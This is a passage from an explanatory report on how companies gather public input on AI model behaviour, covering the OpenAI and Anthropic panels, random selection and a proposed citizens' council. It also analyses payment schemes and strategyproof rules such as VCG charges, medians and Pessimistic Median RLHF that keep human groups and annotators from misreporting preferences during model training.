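The experiment did not give the public control over Claude. Participants read that their rules would "directly instruct" a chatbot, but at the time Claude relied on a constitution curated by Anthropic's employees.

### OpenAI's panel of 2025

OpenAI's collective alignment exercise avoided some of these translation problems by asking people about examples. According to OpenAI, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best response. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

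OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, so it decided which disagreements the panel could express. It then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Their agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

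The 80% figure doesn't directly measure support for the Spec. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would reach 50%. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Its rankings might therefore match the panel's where the Spec is vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked these against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then revised the proposals during internal review without asking participants whether the final versions matched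 what they had meant.

Two second-hand summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on three of the outcomes:

| What participants favoured | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
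| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and better safeguards |

In these three cases, OpenAI adopted the panel's view immediately only where it fit what the Spec already said. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message that seems harmless alone can be dangerous when a campaign produces millions of versions. But by the same argument, the company can set aside a popular view whenever it sees a risk the survey did not cover.

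According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. An approved change may take time to reach users, because the Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to achieve up to three months later.

The revised Spec of September 2025 included several improvements based on the panel's input, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes on three later revisions, the last in August 2026, mention no new panel. Public consultation has continued in other forms. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that forums Meta began with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have grown into a cross-industry programme that asks people around the world how companies should design AI.

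### What a random draw changes

Neither company drew its panel at random from the users of its models, but a company could do so. Suppose a million users share a model and a lottery picks 1,000 of them to settle a default. Each panel member has a thousandth of the say, compared with a millionth if everybody voted. Before the draw, however, each user has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked:

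chance of being picked × share of the say = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Choosing a panel by lottery doesn't change anyone's expected share of the decision, because a larger panel raises each person's chance of being selected but reduces each member's share by the same factor. The few people selected get much more influence and everyone else gets none, so the average influence per person across the whole population stays the same.

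A panel's main advantage is that it saves effort. Suppose a model has a million users, understanding the question takes an hour, which people value at $20, and a well-informed choice is worth an average of one dollar more to each user. If all the users study the question, they spend $20 million worth of time to gain $1 million. If only a panel of 1,000 people studies it, the same gain costs $20,000.

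A larger say also gives each panel member more reason to study the issues. On the earlier estimate of 1/*n*, a member has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of casting the deciding vote, so the vote is worth about $1,000 to all users together, compared with $1 when everybody votes. A purely selfish member would still gain only a tenth of a cent from a default worth one dollar to them, so the argument works only if members care about other people or the organiser pays them to study.

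The two exercises hardly test this argument, because neither gave participants much to study. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate together. OpenAI likewise concludes that people need more context and time.

If a panel's 1,000 members are drawn at random and all take part, its result will be within about 3 percentage points of the whole population's in 95% of draws. But a group that makes up one user in a thousand has a 37% chance of having nobody on the panel, even if the decision affects that group most. Real panels also lose people who decline the invitation, don't speak the language or fail a screening test. Organisers can adjust for age or income, but it is much harder to adjust for interest in the subject.

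People who were not picked may also ask why they should accept the result. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. A lottery is fair in that everyone has the same chance, but the procedure also includes the choice of questions, the editing and the company's right to refuse. OpenAI adds that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find it harder to interpret.

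Rose argues that the public should define values and priorities while experts handle the technical work. He reports that trust in Taiwan rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government adopted digital consultation, though many other things changed in those years. The division of labour between the public and experts is hard to maintain, because deciding whether to merge two statements, or whether a political message is too dangerous, takes expertise but also affects whose values the model follows.

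### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes moving the final decision on a model's principles from companies to a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

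Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects many private customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard. Members would therefore have time to study and would make a decision with consequences, unlike participants in the earlier exercises. Choosing three constitutions leaves some room for disagreement, but everyone who uses a particular model would still get the one its developer picked.

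The council would be less representative than a larger panel. Suppose 45% of the public prefers one of two constitutions. Before any discussion, a majority of a random council of 100 would prefer it about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a panel of 1,000. Members may change their minds as they learn more, which is the purpose of the briefing, but this will also make their views differ from those of the public they represent.

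Outsiders would have considerable control over what the council sees. Members would select constitutions but not draft them. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so AI companies could help teach the people who judge their proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would vet the training material and check the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.

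Concentrating influence in a council also attracts pressure on its members. A company with large federal contracts at stake could gain a great deal by persuading a few of 100 known people over two years, whereas nobody would spend much to change one vote among a million. The council would need rules on lobbying and gifts much like those for a legislature. Frazier presents the plan as a sketch and accepts that it may have fatal flaws. Rose supports the idea as a way to move from public input towards public oversight.

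## Charging groups for their influence on a jointly trained model

Panel members get a larger say than other users without paying for it, but people can also be charged for their influence. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else, so participants pay nothing if their reports don't change the outcome. Researchers have proposed such charges for organisations that train a model together and for annotators who judge a model's responses.

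### Three groups and one default

Suppose three groups of clinics share a model that drafts letters to patients, and they must choose between detailed letters (default X) and brief ones (default Y). Group 1 values X over Y by $5,000 a year. Groups 2 and 3 value Y over X by $3,000 and $4,000 a year. Each group reports its value, and the rule picks the default with the higher total, so Y wins by $7,000 to $5,000.

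Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, state the general formula for the charges:

charge to a group = (highest total value the others could have had) − (total value the others get from the chosen outcome)

Without group 1, Y would still have won, so group 1 pays 0. Without group 2, X would have won by 5 to 4. Group 2's report leaves the other two groups worse off by 1 in total, so group 2 pays 1. Without group 3, X would have won by 5 to 3, so group 3 pays 2.

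No group can gain by lying on its own, because the other groups' reports determine the price it faces. Group 2 pays 1 for Y if it reports more than 1, and Y is worth 3 to it. If Y were worth only 0.5 to group 2, an honest report would let X win, and exaggerating enough to make Y win would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.5. Group 1 could make X win by reporting more than 7, but it would then pay 7 for a default worth 5 to it.

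The same reasoning works for any number of groups and options. After the charge, a group's payoff is its true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report cannot change. The group therefore wants the outcome with the highest sum of its true value and the others' reported values. The rule picks that outcome if the group reports its values truthfully.

The protection covers only groups that act alone. If groups 2 and 3 both report 10, Y wins by 20 to 5. It would also have won with either of them missing, so neither pays anything. They get the same default as before and save 3.

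### Why the organiser can't simply return the money

The honest groups paid 3 in total. If the organiser shares this out equally, each group receives 1, but group 1 now has a reason to lie. If it reports 6.9 instead of 5, it still loses the vote but raises group 2's charge to 2.9 and group 3's to 3.9, which increases its own share from 1 to about 2.27.

To avoid this, each group's rebate must not depend on its own report. But no set of such rebates can return the full revenue in every case. Let each group report either its true value or zero, which gives eight cases:

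- If all three tell the truth, the revenue is 3.
- If only group 2 reports zero, X wins and group 1 pays 4.
- If only group 3 reports zero, X wins and group 1 pays 3.
- In the other five cases, nobody pays anything.

The four cases with an even number of zero reports bring in 3 altogether, and the four with an odd number bring in 7. When one group switches its report between its true value and zero, the number of zero reports changes between even and odd, but that group's rebate stays the same. Each group therefore receives the same total rebate in the even cases as in the odd ones, so the rebates can't add up to 3 in one set and 7 in the other.

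Some of the money therefore has to go to someone whose reports don't affect the result. The company that trains the model could keep this money to help cover the cost of training. But VCG charges arise only when the groups disagree and the decision is close, so the company would profit from close disagreements.

### What happens as users multiply

With two options, a group on the winning side pays its own value minus the margin of victory, or nothing if the margin is larger. In the example the margin is 2, so groups 2 and 3 pay 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. If there are two groups of each kind, Y wins by 14 to 10. No group on the winning side has a value above the margin of 4, so nobody pays, and no group would have changed the result by staying away.

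The charges don't disappear when the margin is uncertain. Suppose a million users report their values, and the total is equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 in favour of X to $100,000 in favour of Y. A user who values Y by $1 decides the result only if the others favour X by less than $1, which has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening. In that case, the user pays 50 cents on average for something worth a dollar. Before the vote, the expected charge and the expected net gain from reporting are therefore both 0.00025 cents.

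The same user would still lose about 2.5 cents on average by claiming a value of $100, because they would risk paying up to $100 for a default worth $1. If they claimed $2, they would lose only 0.00025 cents. VCG payments therefore still make honesty the best strategy with a million users, but the benefit is too small to justify spending even a few seconds working out an honest answer.

### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

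When a few large groups share a model, both their influence and their charges can be substantial. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city or departments of a company. The groups have similar values but different priorities, and training a separate model for each would cost too much.

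Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The rewards can't be negative, and they are scaled in one of two ways: either the highest reward is 1, or all the rewards add up to 1. A member's value for a trained model is the average reward of its responses. The platform trains the model to maximise

sum over groups of (reported size × average reward of the model's responses) − penalty for moving away from the initial model

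Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it gives some reward even to its least favourite response, it gains by reporting a lower reward for that response, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest reward is already zero, it needs a more complicated lie. Sun and colleagues proved that such a lie exists under a condition they consider very likely to hold. Only a group that likes all responses equally can be sure it has nothing to gain.

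Suppose two groups have one member each, and the initial model is equally likely to give response A or response B. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 1. If both report these values honestly, their preferences cancel out and the model doesn't change. If group 1 claims to value B at 0 and the platform trains at a strength of 4, the model gives A 88% of the time.

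| Group 1's report | Chance of A | Value to group 1 | Charge to group 1 | Group 1's net payoff | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| False | 88% | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The lie raises the value of the model to group 1 by 0.19, but it raises the charge by 0.27. Sun and colleagues calculate the charge with a version of the VCG formula:

charge to a group = (others' score for the model trained without that group) − (others' score for the actual model)

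Here the others' score is their total value minus the training penalty. In the example, a model trained for group 2 alone would be worth 0.94 to it, with a penalty of 0.08, so the score would be 0.86. When both groups are honest, the model is worth 0.75 to group 2 and there is no penalty, so group 1 pays the difference, 0.86 − 0.75 = 0.11. A group therefore pays both for making the model less useful to others and for moving it away from the initial model.

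Sun and colleagues proved that each group then does best by reporting both its size and its rewards honestly, whatever the others report. An honest group also never pays more than the trained model is worth to it, compared with having no model. In the example, each honest group pays 0.11 for a model identical to the initial one, so both would do better to refuse the service if they could use the initial model for free.

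### How much freedom the platform has

A platform has little room to charge groups less while still making honesty their best choice. Sun and colleagues proved this for cases where small changes in the reports lead to small changes in the trained model, as they do with the usual training penalty. In those cases, any other charges that make honesty a group's best choice can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the platform also never pays a group to take part, their charges are the lowest possible.

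Group sizes complicate the proof because they are whole numbers, which leaves gaps between possible reports. Sun and colleagues close the gaps by considering a group that likes every response equally. Such a group has no effect on training, whatever size it claims, so its charge must be the same for every size.

The method works because the training objective is a sum, which lets the platform separate one group's value from everyone else's. It does not apply to some fairness objectives, such as making the model as good as possible for the worst-off group.

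In practice, the reward models used in training contain errors. If each reward is within *ε* of the value the group reported, a group of size *w* can gain at most 2 × *w* × *ε* by misreporting its rewards. For a hospital with 200 staff and errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 4. If the highest reward is 1, the hospital's total value can be as high as 200, and the limit is 2% of that maximum. Sun and colleagues expect groups to stay honest when the possible gain is too small to justify searching for a profitable lie.

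The charges are expensive to calculate. To find the charge for one group, the platform has to train the model again without it, so ten groups require ten additional training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- **Reusing saved versions.** The platform compares the final model with versions it saved during training. This needs no additional training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be best.
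- **Stopping early.** The platform trains without each group for a shorter time. Honesty remains best, but the formula can produce a negative charge, in which case the platform has to pay the group.

The mechanism treats each group as a single participant with known preferences. A hospital whose doctors and nurses disagree still has to combine their views into one reward model. A nurse may have reason to misreport preferences to the hospital, even if the hospital has no reason to misreport to the platform.

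### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. In one task the model acted as an assistant, and one group valued harmlessness while the other valued humour. In the other task it summarised Reddit posts, and one group valued faithfulness while the other valued overall quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computing time, the researchers trained one model for each reward, blended these models into a set of candidates, and used the rule to choose among them.

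The researchers tested two kinds of lie. A group could overstate its size, which requires no knowledge of the others, or exaggerate how its preferences differed from the other group's. Either lie could make the chosen model more valuable to the group that told it. With the charges included, honesty gave the highest net payoff in every case.

An additional simulation used scores from an earlier paper for three groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their true sizes were 4, 5 and 3. The helpfulness group claimed various sizes while the others stayed honest:

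| Size claimed | Value to the helpfulness group | Charge | Net payoff | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The rule still chose the same candidate when the group claimed 6 members. Claiming 12 got the group the model it liked best and left the other two groups with nothing. Without charges, the larger claim would have nearly quadrupled the group's payoff.

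Small lies reduce a group's net payoff much less than large ones. In 100,000 simulated cases with five groups and ten possible responses, one group overstated its reward for its favourite response and understated its reward for its least favourite by the same amount. When the amount was 0.01, the group's value rose by about 0.009 before charges, but its net payoff fell by about 0.0008. This loss was about 77 times the loss when the amount was 0.001. A group therefore loses very little by misreporting slightly, and might do so through carelessness or to make a point.

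No real organisations took part or paid charges. The theorem had already established that honesty would be best, so the main new finding is how much groups could gain by lying when there were no charges. No one has tested whether a hospital's managers would understand the formula and trust it enough to report honestly.

### Charging individual annotators

Park and colleagues apply the same idea to the annotators who judge a model's answers. Each annotator divides 100% among the possible answers to show how much they like each one, rather than choosing one. This gives more information than a comparison does, but it also makes exaggeration easier.

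Suppose one annotator gives the first of two answers 60% and the second 40%, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer, then scales the results up to 100%. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the combined opinion is one-third for the first answer and two-thirds for the second. If the first annotator instead claims to favour the first answer by about 87% to 13%, the lowest figures become 20% and about 13%, and the combined opinion becomes 60% to 40%, which matches the annotator's real opinion.

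This lie works just as well against a million other annotators as against one, because a single low figure counts in full.

The remedy uses a measure of the distance between two opinions. It picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each annotator for how much their report increases the total distance from the others' reports. Park and colleagues proved that each annotator then does best by reporting honestly, and that the result maximises social welfare. They also showed that several familiar ways of averaging opinions, including the geometric mean, fit this scheme if the developer chooses the right measure of distance.

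The guarantee assumes that annotators weigh distance against money exactly as the formula does. An annotator who cares more about the result than the formula assumes, as a political campaigner might, can find it worthwhile to exaggerate and pay the higher charge.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that an AI company could build them into annotators' payments. Their experiments with models that summarised Reddit posts tested ways of learning and combining different people's preferences, but not the charges.

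*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) presents a mechanism for annotators who return repeatedly and may lie now to gain influence or payment later. The mechanism keeps them honest, and its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Bidding for the next word

Advertisers are used to paying for influence. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction in which several advertisers jointly shape one text. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a bid. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and drawing one. The auction combines the advertisers' probabilities at every step, using their bids as weights:

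combined probability of a word = sum of (bid × that advertiser's probability) ÷ sum of bids

Suppose a hotel's model gives the word "resort" a probability of 70%, an airline's model gives it 10%, and the hotel bids 3 against the airline's 1. The combined probability is (3 × 70% + 1 × 10%)/4, or 55%.

The charges work like those in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Before choosing a word, the auction draws a random number. For some draws, "resort" would have appeared even if the hotel had bid nothing, so the hotel pays nothing. For others, the word appears only if the hotel's bid reaches a threshold, and the hotel then pays that threshold. If a draw produces "resort" only when the word's combined probability is at least 40%, the threshold is a bid of 1, so the hotel pays 1 although it bid 3. Averaged over all draws, the hotel pays about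 0.38 per word.

These payments require that a higher bid always moves the probabilities closer to what the bidder wants. The formula above has this property, but a common alternative that averages the logarithms of the probabilities does not. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, two advertisers both want a certain word to appear 50% of the time and disagree only about two other words. If only one of them bids, the logarithmic rule makes the shared word appear 50% of the time, but if both bid equally, it appears 56% of the time.

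Dütting and colleagues tried both rules with a modified version of Google's Bard and two invented brands, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. With the simple average, the advertisement mentioned both brands when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. With the logarithmic rule, it mentioned both only at 45% and 50%. When two invented hotels competed instead, the advertisement produced with the simple average sometimes mixed up their names, promoting a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel".

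The auction does not ensure that advertisers are honest about what they want the text to say. Dütting and colleagues assume that everyone knows the advertisers' models, so an advertiser can only choose its bid. They consider it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from distorting its model's probabilities one word at a time.

The hotel could save money, however, if it could distort its model's probabilities. Suppose it submits a model that always chooses "resort" and lowers its bid from 3 to 1. The combined probability is (1 × 100% + 1 × 10%)/2, which is still 55%, but the average charge falls from 0.38 to 0.17. The hotel would find this much harder to get right over a whole sentence than in a choice between two words, and that difficulty is the auction's main protection.

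| Proposal | What participants report | What the charges guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Group size and reward model | Honesty is best for each group acting alone | Collusion and disagreement within groups |
| Park and colleagues | Percentages for each answer | Honesty is best for each annotator acting alone | Collusion and annotators who care unusually strongly |
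| Dütting and colleagues | A bid, with the model assumed known | A higher bid brings a result closer to the bidder's known preference | Whether the submitted model is honest |

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary advertising auctions don't solve the problem because they were designed for separate advertising slots, whereas several advertisers can shape the same generated text.

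### Wealth buys influence

VCG payments measure how much people care by how much they would pay. Suppose group 1's clinics serve poor districts and would value detailed letters at 10 if they had the same budget as the other groups. Brief letters would then lose 7 to 10. With its actual budget, group 1 can offer only 5, so brief letters win. The charges don't correct this, because they also measure the harm to group 1 by what it can afford.

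Sun and colleagues appear to avoid the problem by putting every member's rewards on the same scale, so that a group's official weight depends on its size and not its wealth. But a rich group can buy additional weight by overstating its size. In the simulation with three groups, suppose the helpfulness group would pay twice as much for good responses as the mechanism assumes. If it reports its true size of 4 members, its net payoff is 2 × 1.05 − 0.62 = 1.48. If it claims 8, its payoff rises to 2 × 3.54 − 5.37 = 1.71, but the total value to all groups, measured on the common scale, falls from 6.94 to 4.68.

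Dütting and colleagues contrast their auction with methods that use no money and give all participants equal weight. Few people would object to letting the highest bidder have the most say in advertising, but many would object to it for a default that affects patients or the general public.

One reply is to give everyone an equal budget of credits to use instead of money, as voting systems with quadratic pricing usually do. Another is to use rules that need no payments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes several such rules under which honest reporting is still the best strategy.

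Charging money is easier to defend within one organisation. If three departments of a company pay from budgets set by the same management, their bids reflect the company's priorities, and management can give a small department more to spend. Separate hospitals have unequal budgets and no common owner, so the objection still applies to them.

### Users don't expect a bill for their opinions

A chatbot user who gives a thumbs down thinks they are doing the company a favour, so charging for it would probably discourage people from rating. The average charge would also be far smaller than the cost of collecting it, as the example with a million users showed.

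A developer can pay people for honest answers instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the right answer, for example by comparing their answers with other people's. These methods also deal with carelessness, which VCG payments don't, because a careless annotator pays nothing under VCG if their random answers happen not to change anything.

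The objection is much weaker for hospitals or departments. They already sign contracts and share the cost of training, so an additional charge on the invoice would not be strange. Each also has enough influence to gain from lying, which makes calculating the charges worth the platform's effort.

### Collusion and false identities

A few participants can collude more easily than many. Three hospitals in one city know each other, and groups 2 and 3 from the first example could agree to report 10 each. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement. If group 2 reported its true value of 3 instead, it would still pay nothing, and group 3 would have to pay 2.

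Collusion can also change the result. Suppose Y were worth only 1 to each of groups 2 and 3, so that X should win by 5 to 2. If both groups report 10, Y wins and neither pays anything. Together they gain 2, while group 1 loses 5.

A single group can do the same by pretending to be two. If group 1 registers as two groups that each value X at 10, X wins by 20 to 7. X would still win if either one were absent, so neither pays anything. Group 1 gains 5, and the other groups lose 7. Anyone who can open a second account on a public chatbot could try this.

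A platform that serves a few hospitals can check who they are and count their staff, which rules out invented groups and makes overstated sizes easy to detect. Exaggerated preferences are harder to prove. The platform could compare each hospital's reward model with the edits its staff later make to the letters, but hospitals that know about these checks may tell their staff what to edit.

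## Training rules that leave no gain from misreporting

VCG payments discourage lying by making it expensive. Some other rules leave users nothing to gain from lying, without any payments. Suppose three users share a model with a formality setting that runs from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal.

If the developer uses the mean, honest reports produce a setting of 5. The user whose ideal is 4 can report 1 instead, which brings the mean down to exactly 4. If the developer uses the median, honest reports produce a setting of 4 and nobody can gain by lying. The user whose ideal is 9 could report anything from 4 to 10 without changing the result, and a report below 4 could only move the setting further from 9.

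### What each user can reach

Wojtowicz and colleagues, building on 1990 work by Barberà and Peleg, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. A user's menu contains every outcome they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each user the best outcome on their menu.

| User's ideal | Menu under the mean | Best setting on it | Menu under the median | Best setting on it |
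|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 to 7.67 | 4.33 | 4 to 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.67 to 7 | 4 | 2 to 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 to 5.33 | 5.33 | 2 to 4 | 4 |

If all three users report honestly, the mean gives a setting of 5. Each of them could get a setting they prefer by misreporting, so all three have a reason to lie. The median of the same honest reports is 4, and no user can get a setting they prefer by changing their report. If everyone lies skilfully under the mean, they report 0, 2 and 10, and the setting is also 4. The median produces that setting without users having to guess what the others will report.

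A user's influence under the median depends on how opinions are spread. If a million other users have ideals spread evenly from 0 to 10, the two reports nearest the middle are about 0.00001 apart, and one more user can't move the median by more than that. One user can shift the mean by at most about the same amount. But if half of the others want 2 and half want 9, one more user can choose any setting in between, much as one voter can break a tie.

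The median also gives the smallest total distance from users' ideals, 7 in the example compared with 8 for the mean. It is therefore the better choice if a user's loss is proportional to the distance. If the loss is the square of the distance, which gives large distances more weight, the mean is better, with a total loss of 26 compared with 29 for the median.

Moulin's result that the median is strategyproof holds for any single-peaked preferences on one scale. The same reasoning works for any fixed position in the order of reports, so a developer who wants a cautious default could use the report a quarter of the way up. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* adds that the median also withstands misreporting by groups, which VCG payments do not. To lower the setting from 4, someone who honestly reports 4 or more has to report less than 4, and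 that person doesn't want a lower setting. A user can still gain by creating false identities. If the user whose ideal is 9 opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each, the median becomes 9.

### When decisions are linked

Language models have many features that people care about, and a developer could take the median of users' opinions on each one separately. This stops being strategyproof when the features compete. Suppose a model has room to end its answers with either a worked example or a safety warning, but not both:

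| User | Value of an example | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The warning has the higher median value, so the model adds warnings, which Cara and Dev prefer. Ben can change this by claiming that an example is worth 4 to him. That raises the median value of an example to 4, and the model adds examples instead.

Ben gains because reporting a higher value for examples makes the model include them instead of the warning. If the model could include either addition, both or neither, it would include each one whose median value was above zero, and exaggerating a value would achieve nothing. But real features often conflict, as examples and the warning do here. For instance, a reply can't be very short and also explain every step.

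### How one annotator can outweigh ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether preference training could remove the incentive to lie without payments. In their setting, *k* annotators each compare *n* pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. Each annotator values a response as a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the model with the highest average value. Annotators who lie answer every comparison as if they held a single false set of weights.

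They proved that a single liar can ruin the result of an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each annotator's weights separately and then adds up the values. A version of their example with simple numbers has eleven annotators. Ten of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain football club, also with a weight of 1. The largest weight the method allows is 10, and the model can give one of two responses:

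- Response A scores 0.99 for accuracy and doesn't mention the club.
- Response B is inaccurate, scores 0.01 for mentioning the club, and rhymes, which earns it a score of 1 on a feature that nobody cares about.

If everyone answers honestly, A has a total value of 9.9 and B has 0.01. The football fan could claim a weight of 10 on the club, but that would raise B only to 0.1. If the fan instead pretends to love rhymes, with a weight of 10, B appears to be worth 10 and wins. The fan gains 0.01, while the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

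An annotator can claim a large weight by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with a weight of 1 on accuracy chooses a response that scores one point higher on accuracy only 73% of the time, while a person with a weight of 10 on rhymes chooses the rhyming response almost every time. Annotators who reliably chose accurate responses would also get large weights, so ten of them would be much harder to outvote than the ten in the example.

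Kleine Buening and colleagues found a different weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to do as well as possible for whoever benefits least. Suppose response A is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, while response B is worth 0.75 to the first annotator and 0.375 to the second. The method picks A. If the first annotator pretends to find A worthless, the method picks B, and that annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

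### Why complete protection can cost so much

A method could avoid all such lies by ignoring most of the reports, but the result may be very poor. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule:

1. Take a single prompt and several possible responses, and give each response a feature of its own. Annotators can then value the responses in any way at all.
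2. Turn each annotator's ranking into values: 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the rest.
3. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule that picks the same response. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must either follow one particular annotator or only ever choose between two fixed responses.
4. Suppose it follows one annotator, who ranks P first and Q second, while everyone else ranks Q first and P last. The rule picks P, which has a total value of about 1. Q would have been worth almost *k*.
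5. Suppose it only ever chooses between two fixed responses. If every annotator's top two choices are other responses, the rule picks something with almost no value to anyone.

Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help. Suppose each of *k* annotators has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, which they value almost as much. Following a randomly drawn annotator then produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost *k*. A strategyproof method may therefore get a tenth of the possible value with ten annotators, and a thousandth with 1,000.

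This is a worst case, and most populations would lose less. But collecting more data doesn't remove it, so a developer who wants a better guarantee has to restrict the range of preferences the rule must handle or accept some incentive to lie. An and Du suggest rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that choose the response that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one.

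### The Pessimistic Median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own algorithm does both. It restricts the problem so that a median works, and it accepts a small incentive to lie because the developer has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
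2. Work out how far off each estimate could be, which gives a range of plausible weights for each annotator.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across annotators, one feature at a time. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible model by its value under whichever of these medians makes it look worst.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose three annotators' estimated weights for formality are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.9, where a negative weight means the annotator dislikes formality. If each estimate could be off by 0.3, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. A formal model might then be slightly harmful and an informal one might be more harmful, so the algorithm keeps the model neutral. If the estimates could be off by only 0.1, the median would be between 0.1 and 0.3, and the algorithm would make the model as formal as possible.

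The uncertainty lets an annotator gain by lying. In the first case, the annotator with a weight of 0.2 can answer as if their weight were 0.6. The median then can't be lower than 0.3, so the model becomes formal, which this annotator prefers to neutral. Such lies are fairly harmless, because they exaggerate a real preference and help the developer get its direction right. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that their welfare guarantee still holds if every annotator adopts a strategy that is always at least as good for them as any other.

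The two main assumptions behind the guarantees are that annotators' values are weighted sums of features the developer already knows, and that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption rules out the kind of link between features that let Ben gain, and it is a strong assumption for language models. So far only theorems support the algorithm, because Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments.

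### What the guarantees require

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are:

gain from lying ≤ *κ* × √(*d*/*n*)

loss of average welfare ≤ √(*d*/*k*) + *κ* × *k* × √(*d*/*n*)

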